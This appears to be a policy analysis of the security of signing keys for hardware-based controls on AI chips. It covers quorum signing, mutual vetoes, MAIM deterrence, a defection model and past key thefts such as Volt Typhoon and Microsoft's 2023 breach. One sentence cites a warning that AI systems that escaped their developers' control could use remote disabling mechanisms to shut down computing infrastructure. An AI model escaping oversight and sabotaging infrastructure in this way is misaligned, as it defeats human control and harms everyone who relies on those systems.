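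The key in Petrie's 2024 firmware design would be far easier to protect from foreign intelligence services. One licence covers a whole chip for about a week, so a million chips need fewer than two signatures a second. The authority could also sign licences in advance on a machine with no network connection, because the licences do not depend on a fresh random number from the chip. But firmware licensing is more vulnerable to smugglers and other owners who attack the chip physically.

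Standards for key storage already exist. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points to FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that sets four increasing levels of security for devices that store keys. It covers physical protection, software and resistance to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from signals such as a device's power use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests routine audits against similar standards written for AI hardware.

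The same paper distinguishes attackers who spend heavily but want to avoid discovery from those who do not mind being discovered. It makes this distinction about people who tamper with chips, but it also matters for the places where an authority stores its keys. A foreign service would usually want to remain hidden in peacetime, so seals and alarms that reveal tampering should help deter it. They would deter it much less at the start of a war.

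Dispersed backups lower the risk of destruction but raise the risk of theft. Suppose each of the five holders keeps a second copy at another site, and each site has an independent 10% chance of compromise. The chance of theft from any one holder rises to 19%, while the chance that the holder loses both copies falls to 1%. With a three-of-five quorum, the rival would now have a 5.1% chance of gaining the power to sign.

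The authority can correct for this by raising the quorum. With a four-of-five quorum, the chance of theft is about 0.55% and the chance of loss about 0.1%, both below the 0.9% for three of five without backups. Encrypting the backups should reduce the extra risk of theft, though the holders must then store and protect the decryption keys. Backups do not help when a holder refuses to sign.

### Batch keys and national keys

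Even with these protections, a rival who succeeded once might control every governed chip. To limit this risk, Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches. Suppose an authority divides its chips into twenty equal batches, and each batch key has an independent 2% chance of theft. On average the rival would control 2% of the chips, the same as if one key with a 2% chance of theft governed them all. Using twenty keys raises the chance of losing at least one key from 2% to 33%, but it reduces the chance of losing control of most of the chips from 2% to a negligible level.

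A government that fears a sudden nationwide shutdown should welcome that exchange. It looks less attractive to an authority that fears secret AI projects, because Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and a single batch could easily be larger than that.

Batch keys help little if the authority stores them all in one vault. If twenty batches each had five separate key holders, the system would need 100 holders, or 200 sites if every holder kept a backup elsewhere. Some holders would probably be less careful than others. They would also probably buy equipment from the same few suppliers, in which case one flaw could again expose all the keys.

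Changing the key also adds to manufacturing costs. Petrie chose to wire the public key into the chip because a key written in after manufacture could be wrong, by accident or on purpose. To change a wired-in key, the manufacturer would have to alter at least one of the masks, the templates that define a chip's circuits. This would probably encourage large batches.

A national key applies the same idea to countries. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need a licence from the government of the country where they are meant to operate. No foreign government could then stop a country's chips by refusing to sign, and a thief could not take over the world's chips with one key. This would also answer much of Castro's objection that foreign buyers will not trust a licence controlled from Washington.

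National keys would weaken control over dangerous AI, because each government could approve whatever it liked on its own territory. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments would also gain substantially more power over individual users, which they could abuse. Security would vary by country, and anyone who stole a careless government's licensing key could run any chips smuggled out of that country. The theft would not put a better-defended country's data centres at risk, but a great power's own key would still cover enough chips to be a major target.

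### Long licences and emergency delivery

Emergency delivery routes and licences valid for days help mainly against an attack on the network, though longer licences also give the authority time to recover a lost key from a backup. Neither measure protects the key or helps against a false stop order.

Emergency delivery is one of the easier parts of the system to secure. The authority doesn't need to trust a courier or a satellite company with any secret, because nobody can alter a licence without invalidating its signature, and a stolen one is useless on other chips. An enemy who infiltrated the delivery service could delay or destroy licences, so the authority should send duplicates by separate routes. In Petrie's 2025 design, operators would also have to keep the chips powered while they wait, because licences already in transit would not work after a restart.

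### Whether narrower mechanisms are safer

Designers could also make a key less dangerous by giving it less power. The proposals closest to this idea only partly follow it. The January 2024 CNAS report would limit which chips the key affects by applying verification and operating licences mainly to data-centre chips, and it rejects secret monitoring and insecure back doors. But it also proposes a flexible platform for whatever controls policymakers might need later, with a security module that could force owners to install new firmware.

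*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, recommends running controls on a small number of well-protected components, so that engineers have less to defend. This should leave intruders fewer flaws to exploit, but it does not limit what they could do with a stolen key. The paper also favours flexibility, on the grounds that nobody can predict which controls governments will need.

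Flexibility matters because a thief can send any signed message the chip will accept, whatever the lawful holder intended the key for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes letting an update to a chip's rules change the conditions for accepting later updates, so anyone who stole enough keys could rewrite the whole system. But the proposal also allows different kinds of update to require different approvers, which would limit what each group of keys could do.

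Some mechanisms that look narrow still leave a rival with considerable power. In a December 2024 paper, CNAS argued that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and said it did not advocate one. But the chips would stop, after a delay, if the authority declined to renew their licences or an intruder destroyed its keys. RAND's "fixed set" caps how many chips can communicate with each other. The CNAS paper describes a version that the exporter could adjust after sale, which would presumably need a key, unlike a cap set at the factory.

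*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to full kill switches because many threats do not require a complete halt, and a halt would disrupt other work on the same machines. It proposes continuous control over a chip's performance instead. How much this would protect chip owners from someone who stole the key depends on the lowest speed the hardware allows. A thief who could slow chips to 1% of their normal performance, the level in RAND's licensing scheme, would hardly need a kill switch. Chips would be much less useful targets if no signed message could slow them below half speed.

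Narrow mechanisms offer the most protection when the hardware enforces the limit, and Aarne and Petrie describe two such limits. One is a baseline of permitted uses that no later rule could remove. It might always let small clusters run any program, and let larger ones run AI models that the authorities had already approved as safe. The other is a ratchet, under which new rules may relax restrictions but never tighten them. The simplest ratchet lets owners refuse any update they do not want. A rival that stole the signing keys could then remove restrictions from chips it holds, but it could not force a shutdown on an owner who refused the update.

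Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions. A ratchet is simpler, but owners could decline updates that fix security flaws, including flaws that let them evade the rules. An authority that discovered a new danger from AI also couldn't tighten the rules on chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with very strict rules and relaxing them as evidence of safety accumulates. They think governments might accept this approach after a major AI accident.

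## The case for a shutdown power shared between rivals

Aarne and Petrie describe a "mutual veto", an arrangement in which rivals would openly give each other the power to stop their chips. In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to sign operating licences. Opponents of any shutdown power see foreign control over a country's chips as the worst outcome. Under a mutual veto, a country would accept that control in exchange for equal control over its rival's chips.

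The case for accepting that drawback rests on the fear of falling behind. If AI speeds up AI research, a state with a small lead might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and its new weapons might undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A lagging state that expects this has a reason to attack while it is still strong. With a veto, it could instead make the leader slow down or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use the veto mainly as leverage in negotiations and seldom to switch anything off. They also consider a narrower veto, covering only training runs that advance the frontier or large new deployments of existing models, but think it would be harder to build.

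Each bloc has a veto only if every chip needs a signature from all the blocs. Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite setting, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects chip owners from a single hostile government, but it gives no state a veto.

A leading state would prefer to promise only that its AI work will not threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent. Lagging states have good reason to reject that offer, because they might be too weak to object by the time an unforeseen technology threatened them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states may press for something like a veto early, while they still have military and economic leverage. Aarne and Petrie call both the promise and the veto radical and speculative.

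### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Aarne and Petrie liken the mutual veto to a less explosive form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. That idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that major powers will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The threat should discourage anyone from racing to build it.

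Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will then sabotage American AI work severely enough to delay it by at least six months.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

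Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, thinks the first claim is about 70% likely to be true, and that each of the other two is about 60% likely if the claims before it are true. That makes the chance that all three are true about 25%.

The sabotage could start with cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to data centres, then escalate to missile strikes and wider hostilities. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

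Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A state that relied on counting chips could miss a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence and attack it.

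Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which gives rivals time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice a national power cut, while AI companies automate their research gradually and in private.

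Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A delay may not deter a state that thinks it is competing for world dominance. To deter it, the saboteur might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky research methods to avoid provoking an attack.

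The most serious objection concerns war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might be too frightened to carry out its threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would reduce them.

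Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, was not persuaded by this reply. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat to strike first. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would call for an attack. Mazarr's alternative is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting and dispersing their computing so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Greater resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, and would conflict just as much with a mutual veto.

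### Whether a veto would be safer than sabotage

A mutual veto avoids some of these problems. A refusal to sign destroys nothing, and the state that refused can sign the next day, so it seems less likely than a missile strike to start a war. It would also work on a data centre buried under a mountain, so the threat of a shutdown would survive the security improvements that *Against racing to AGI* raises as a concern.

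The veto also shifts the burden of acting from the lagging state to the leader. MAIM requires the laggard to notice a dangerous project and attack it in time, whereas a veto requires the leader to keep requesting new licences, which the laggard can simply refuse. The laggard would still need to judge whether the leader's work was dangerous, and a false alarm could shut down chips that hospitals and banks also used.

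The main weakness of the veto is that it needs the leader's consent. States can already spy on and sabotage each other's data centres without permission, but a veto works only if the leader installs governed chips and lets its rival hold one of the keys. The leader could also keep a stock of older chips or make new ones without the mechanism. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is unclear how stable a system of sabotage threats would be, but suggests that better monitoring and limits on AI infrastructure would help by making breakout take longer. A veto would need much the same monitoring and limits.

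### How one signatory could hold the others hostage

Aarne and Petrie analyse the dangers of shared control mostly through their system of chip-enforced rules. The rules expire at intervals, and every approver must sign the new version. If the approvers could not agree on the next version in time, all the governed chips would stop. Any approver could therefore demand concessions in return for its signature.

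The danger is greater if one approver has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running. Less drastically, it could block changes to the rules, keeping its rivals under restrictions it has escaped. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of a one-sided failure like this could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

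The first proposed remedy is to let a smaller group of approvers extend the existing rules. The risk depends on how many signatures an extension needs. If one is enough, no approver can block an extension to force concessions from the others, but a single approver could secretly renew old rules for itself. If an extension needs a majority of three blocs, any two can block it to force concessions from the third. With only two blocs, a majority means both, so the choice is between letting either one extend the rules alone and letting either one stop everything.

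The remedy also removes much of what makes a mutual veto attractive to a lagging state, because the power to stop the leader's chips is also what makes hostage-taking possible. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people would welcome this leverage, since it could force other states to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

Voting by supermajority would remove the individual veto, but a coalition could then pass a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one country. Major states would probably insist on a veto to protect themselves.

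A second remedy is the baseline of always-permitted computing, to which chips would return when their rules expired. A refusal to sign would then halt the development of advanced AI but leave many everyday services running. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject even this if it could shut them out of advanced research indefinitely. The baseline also creates a safety risk, because a permanently approved model would remain available even if researchers later found it dangerous.

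The approvers could instead apply the veto only to chips used for research, and give chips that run finished AI systems a baseline that prevents research. That would require a clear boundary between the two uses, which may be hard to enforce because, as Aarne and Petrie note elsewhere, a state can use finished AI systems as research assistants to find better algorithms.

### When it pays to keep the agreement

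Aarne and Petrie use a simple mathematical model to ask whether two rivals would keep an agreement on AI. Each can cooperate or secretly defect. Once one discovers that the other has defected, it defects too, and both race without restrictions. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of an agreement that both sides keep. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, measured against U(C).
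- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war, disastrous misuse of AI or loss of control over it.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0, so the expected value of defecting first is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Keeping the agreement is the better choice if this is below 1.

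For their main example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The first two terms multiply to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so defection is worthwhile only if P(W|D) is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. A government would need odds of nearly three to one in its favour to justify breaking the agreement.

The result depends heavily on both inputs. The same formula gives these limits on the first defector's chance of winning:

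| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 20% | P(doom) = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | No limit | No limit |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

"No limit" means that defecting would not pay even for a state certain to win the race. This happens whenever P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W) is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/U(W), but their formula gives that only when U(W) is 2.) Where the limit is below 0.5, two equally matched states would both prefer to race, even if defecting first gave no advantage.

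The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. If governments valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, Aarne and Petrie think U(W) would be between 2 and 10, and most agreements would fail. If governments cared mainly about keeping what they have, it would be close to 1. Nobody can measure U(W), and an ambitious leader might value victory much more than a cautious one.

Aarne and Petrie base their figure for P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. Wars also count toward the risk, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Some recent estimates are higher. *Why I'm not worried about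 AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) lists estimates of up to 25% from prominent figures but warns that they express personal confidence and have no statistical basis. The model depends on governments' own estimates, which may be lower than those of AI researchers.

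A state that is already ahead is harder to persuade to join. With U(W) at 1.5, a state with an 80% chance of winning would prefer the agreement only if it estimated P(doom) at above about 17%. The laggard could offer concessions. At a P(doom) of 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so concessions that raised its U(C) from 1 to 1.1 would be enough.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests lowering U(W) instead. States would publicly agree to punish a defector by more than it had gained, which would lower U(W) if governments believed the threat. But a state that had won the race outright might be too powerful to punish. Manheim partly relies on a future superintelligence to put matters right, which is a lot to ask of governments.

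Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model probably sets the value of defeat too low, since most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. The agreement would still hold in many cases, but with less room for error.

### Verification compared with enforced rules

The model can also help compare agreements that use chips only to verify that states are following the rules with agreements under which the chips enforce the rules by refusing forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, provided that it dealt with the underlying dangers. The apparent advantage of enforcement is that a state cannot simply decide to ignore the rules.

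One argument for verification over enforced rules is that it leaves both sides free to respond. If one state starts a forbidden training run and the other detects it, the second can begin its own at once. The first then gains little from its head start, and its chance of winning after defecting, P(W|D), stays close to 0.5. Under enforced rules, a state might spend years secretly looking for a way to remove the restrictions on its chips. Its rival's chips would still be restricted when the rival found out, and removing those restrictions might take a long time. In the main example, a state with a 55% chance of winning would expect a value of 0.74 from defecting and would keep the agreement, while one with an 85% chance would expect 1.15 and break it.

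The size of the advantage depends on the flaw. If technicians had to open each chip by hand, a defector would progress slowly and inspectors might catch it. A software flaw could let the defector remove the controls from many chips almost at once.

If an agreement based on verification collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for the most dangerous kinds of work. The race that followed could be faster and more reckless than one without a pause. In the model, this higher P(doom) makes states less willing to defect, but it also makes a collapse worse if they miscalculate. Enforced rules would be safer if a state could win, or cause a disaster, within hours of breaking the agreement, because a rival would have no time to respond. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a fast outcome plausible.

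Verification might also fail to address the danger. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, objects that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, which is a general-purpose technology. It also thinks China would benefit from slowing others down while it tried to catch up. Aarne and Petrie accept part of the first point, since better algorithms can produce more capable AI from the same amount of computing. A cap on chips or training would therefore become less effective over time.

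Supporters of MAIM want verification too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, and Delaney thinks a MAIM system could last only if each side could confirm that the other was complying. MIRI considers this reasoning circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to obtain them. MIRI would set limits earlier, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because these are easier to observe.

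A small licensing power might still be useful alongside verification. A government could claim a shipment of chips had been lost when it had sent them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the authorities could prove they had denied licences to the missing chips, which would reassure other states if the loss was genuine. This requires a licensing key, but the key might cover far fewer working data centres.

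### How a stolen key would change the calculation

The stability condition assumes that each state can reasonably estimate the other's chance of winning if it defects. A stolen governance key can change that chance without the victim knowing. Suppose two states each believe that the first to defect would have a 60% chance of winning. With the values in the main example, defecting is worth 0.81, so both expect the agreement to hold. If one state then steals a key that raises its chance to 85%, defecting becomes worth 1.15 to that state. The victim still calculates 0.81 and expects the agreement to hold.

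A mutual veto is especially vulnerable to key theft. If state A copies state B's licensing key, A can forge B's signature on licences for its own chips. B then loses its veto over A's chips, but A can still stop B's chips by withholding its own signature. This is the one-sided failure that Aarne and Petrie fear. Because A doesn't need to tamper with any chips, inspectors would find A's chips intact and running on valid licences. B might discover the theft only when it refused a licence and A's chips kept running.

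Destroying B's key would be less useful to A, because A's own chips also need B's signature, so A would have to copy the key first. An outside state with few governed chips would not need a copy. By destroying every copy of one signatory's key, it could stop all the signatories' chips once their licences ran out. At first, the other signatories might not be able to tell whether that signatory had lost its key or was withholding its signature to coerce them.

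Spies could also undermine verification. A state that could forge the signed reports from its chips might hide a forbidden training run and gain a longer head start, which would also raise P(W|D). But its rival's chips would keep working, so the rival could still join the race when it discovered the deception.

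## Would intelligence services target the key as they target nuclear command systems?

Opponents of a shutdown power expect a rival's intelligence service to target a governance key in peacetime, much as they believe such services target nuclear command and control. No such key exists, so the evidence has to come from comparable targets, such as power companies, telephone networks and firms that hold valuable signing keys. That evidence leaves little doubt that intelligence services would try, but it is much harder to judge how often they would succeed against a key protected by quorum signing and secure hardware.

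### Motives for breaking in

A service might break in to free its own side's chips, to watch a rival's computing, or to gain the option of disrupting it.

A state under American export controls would gain most from copying a licensing key, because its smuggled chips could then run without permission. Smugglers took an estimated 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The benefit would begin on the day of the theft, without any war or crisis. If the public key were part of the chips' wiring, the benefit would last as long as the chips did.

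An intelligence service might value the licensing authority's records as much as the key. In Petrie's 2025 design, every operation uses up some of a chip's allowance, so the number of licences a data centre requests shows roughly how much computing it does. For the earlier firmware design, Petrie suggests that applicants might have to state who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. A service that read those applications would learn where a rival's largest AI projects were and when they sped up or stopped.

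The option to disrupt would come from pre-positioning, which might pay off only in a war, and perhaps never.

Spying and sabotage conflict, because erasing a rival's keys would end the flow of intelligence, and any visible sabotage would prompt an investigation that might expose other thefts. A service with good access therefore has reason to stay quiet for years. A victim that discovered the intruder could not easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, which could be dangerous in a crisis.

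### What states do to nuclear command systems

According to Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, a state has reason to penetrate a rival's nuclear command system both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to limit damage to itself in wartime by stopping the rival from launching.

Little is publicly known about cyber operations against nuclear command systems. Lindsay cites Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme through which the United States planned to disrupt Soviet military command, and which the other side discovered through espionage. Lindsay also cites Stuxnet and a 2017 press report that the United States may have tampered with data inside North Korea's missile systems. None of these is a confirmed case of hackers getting into a major nuclear power's launch communications. An intelligence service that succeeded would keep it secret, so the lack of a confirmed case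 is weak evidence that none has.

Lindsay stresses that these operations are difficult. The attacker has to gather detailed intelligence over a long period, find specialists who understand the rival's equipment, and rehearse until commanders trust the plan. It also has to predict how the system's operators will respond when parts of it fail. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and Lindsay expects the command system of a working arsenal to be an even harder target.

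Some of these obstacles would be lower for a governance key. Petrie's design is public, and a service could buy or smuggle chips to practise on. A thief could also test a copied licensing key in private by signing a licence for a single chip, but would have no comparable way to test a stolen nuclear launch code. Destroying a key would remain hard to rehearse, because the attacker would have to find every backup and could make only one attempt.

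Fear of the consequences would also deter fewer states from targeting the key than from targeting nuclear command. Lindsay expects attacks on nuclear command to come mainly from other nuclear powers, which have their own forces to fall back on if the operation fails. Breaking into a licensing authority would carry less risk of nuclear retaliation, so states without nuclear weapons might try it too.

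### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Nuclear command has to meet what Lindsay calls the "always-never" criteria. Weapons must always be ready when a legitimate order comes, and nobody else must ever be able to use them. Similarly, a licensing system must always license lawful chips and never license unlawful ones. Safeguards that serve one requirement tend to weaken the other. For example, requiring more signatures for a quorum makes theft harder but sabotage easier.

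In other respects the two targets differ a good deal:

| Feature | Nuclear command and control | Licensing key | Disablement key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of secrets | Many, including codes that identify leaders and codes that unlock weapons | One, or k of n with quorum signing, for each batch of chips | The same |
| Isolation from public networks | Mostly specialised, closely controlled links | Low, if chips need fresh licences online | High, because the key can stay offline |
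| Human checks | Several people at each stage | Impractical for each licence in the 2025 design | Practical for each order |
| Dependence on private firms | Contractors supply equipment that the armed forces operate | High, since firms make the chips and may deliver licences | High, since firms make the chips |
| Frequency of use | Regular exercises, almost never a real launch order | Constant | Almost never |
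| Consequence of failure | An unauthorised launch, or no means of retaliation | Unlicensed chips run, or lawful chips stop | Lawful chips stop, or a dangerous project continues |
| Ease of replacement | Governments can issue new codes | Impossible if wired in, possible by firmware update | The same |

The greatest practical difference is how often the secret is used. Petrie's calculation assumes two licences a day for each security block. A million chips would need about 23,000 signatures a second with 1,000 blocks each, and the 230,000 mentioned earlier with 10,000 blocks each. A false licence request, as one among billions, would attract less attention than a false launch order, because real launch orders almost never occur.

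The signing machines would also have to answer requests that begin in commercial data centres. Petrie suggests that chip makers might deliver licences from their existing servers, to spare the regulator the technical work. An intruder could then attack private companies' networks as well as the government's.

A disablement key would resemble a nuclear launch system much more closely than a constantly used licensing key would, because an authority could keep it offline and have several people approve each rare order. Comparing a licensing key to nuclear command therefore overstates the key's security. The comparison also overstates the harm from a single failure, because chips, unlike destroyed cities, can be switched back on or replaced.

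*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes a narrower comparison with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It describes chips that would begin a risky training run only after several parties had signed, just as these locks require several people to unlock a weapon. The paper calls the idea speculative and says only extreme circumstances might justify it. It also warns that attackers, or AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, could use a remote disabling mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure.

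The comparison with the code locks on nuclear weapons works well for theft. Someone who copies a licensing key still needs chips, just as someone who steals a weapon's code still needs the weapon. The comparison works less well for sabotage, because a bomb normally stays locked, while a data centre needs licences every day.

The history of these locks should also worry anyone who designs a licensing system. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the US Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to zeros until 1977 because commanders feared that real codes would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people in charge of the weapons gave up a safeguard against unauthorized launches to make sure they could launch when ordered.

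### Volt Typhoon

The best public evidence that a great power prepares sabotage in peacetime concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials say works for the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft concluded in May 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

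American agencies were more certain by February 2024, when CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advisory reported intrusions, some lasting at least five years, at organisations that provide communications, energy, transport and water. The American agencies judged with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment.

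They inferred this purpose from the group's behaviour. It took passwords and explored networks but then did very little, which is unusual for spies seeking documents. It also returned to the same victims for years to check that its access still worked. In one case it probably took fresh copies of an organisation's passwords over four years. Holders of a governance key who renewed their shares every year would have to assume that an intruder might be just as persistent.

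Volt Typhoon is still active. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes findings published in October 2026 by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of an American telecommunications company. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors and government bodies. They found that the group repeatedly targeted central management systems, from which an administrator controls many other machines. A licensing authority would run such a system. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that sources named Energy Department facilities among the victims. The department is responsible for building American nuclear warheads, but that does not mean the hackers got near them.

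American countermeasures have had limited success. In early 2024, the FBI broke up a network of hijacked devices that the group used, and the group moved to another that it could rebuild in under two minutes. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports a further operation in August 2026 against a years-long campaign. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report, concludes that American operations have interrupted individual campaigns without much reducing China's capacity for new ones.

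China denies involvement in Volt Typhoon's campaign. *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), carried by the state newspaper China Daily, calls the accusations American disinformation. MeriTalk quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment as naming the campaign, but BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* notes that the 2026 edition does not mention it. The 2026 edition still ranks China as the most active cyber threat to American infrastructure, according to WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities.

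The conclusion that China wants the option to disrupt American infrastructure is well supported, since companies and several governments have reached it. Some doubt remains because the public cannot check the agencies' evidence and the purpose is inferred from behaviour. The case is weaker evidence about a well-guarded key, because some victims were small organisations with limited security and the advisory describes only one confirmed move into a control system. The Record quotes an assessment that many water utilities will never be able to find such intruders, but a licensing authority with a large budget ought to do better.

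### Signing keys and other secrets that intruders have taken

Several past thefts more closely resemble the theft of a governance key. In March 2011 the security company RSA said that intruders had taken information about SecurID, a small device that displays a changing code for logging in to a network. Former employees later told *Wired* that the thieves had taken "seeds", the secret numbers the devices use to calculate their codes. Customers had about 40 million devices. In June RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace customers' devices. RSA's parent company put the cost at $66 million for that quarter. In 2012 the head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) blamed China for the theft.

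Western services have reportedly done much the same. In February 2015 *The Intercept*, using documents Edward Snowden had leaked, reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had stolen encryption keys from Gemalto. The company made about two billion SIM cards a year. These chips identify a phone to its network, and with their keys an intelligence service could decode mobile calls without help from the phone company. Gemalto said that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but that they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale.

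RSA and Gemalto attracted spies because they handled copies of secrets that were also inside their customers' devices. Petrie's main design avoids this by keeping only public keys on the chip. But Petrie also suggests adding some blocks that share a secret with the authority, in case the public-key cryptography fails. If a million chips each had 1,000 such blocks with different 256-bit keys, the authority would have to guard a billion secrets, which at about 32 gigabytes would fit on a memory stick.

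Microsoft's loss of a signing key in 2023 is the closest precedent. A group that American officials link to China used the key to forge the digital passes that give access to email accounts. It read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, whose department ran the export controls on AI chips. The group also took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which discovered the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

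The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. But it had stopped replacing such keys after a manual replacement led to a major outage, and it had no automatic warning that a key was too old. The key was meant only for personal accounts, but a flaw let it work on business and government accounts.

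A licensing authority could easily make the same mistakes. It would be reluctant to change its keys if an error might stop every data centre in the country, and a key for one batch of chips might work on others because of a design fault. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key once it knew about the theft, but an authority could not do that for chips with a wired-in public key.

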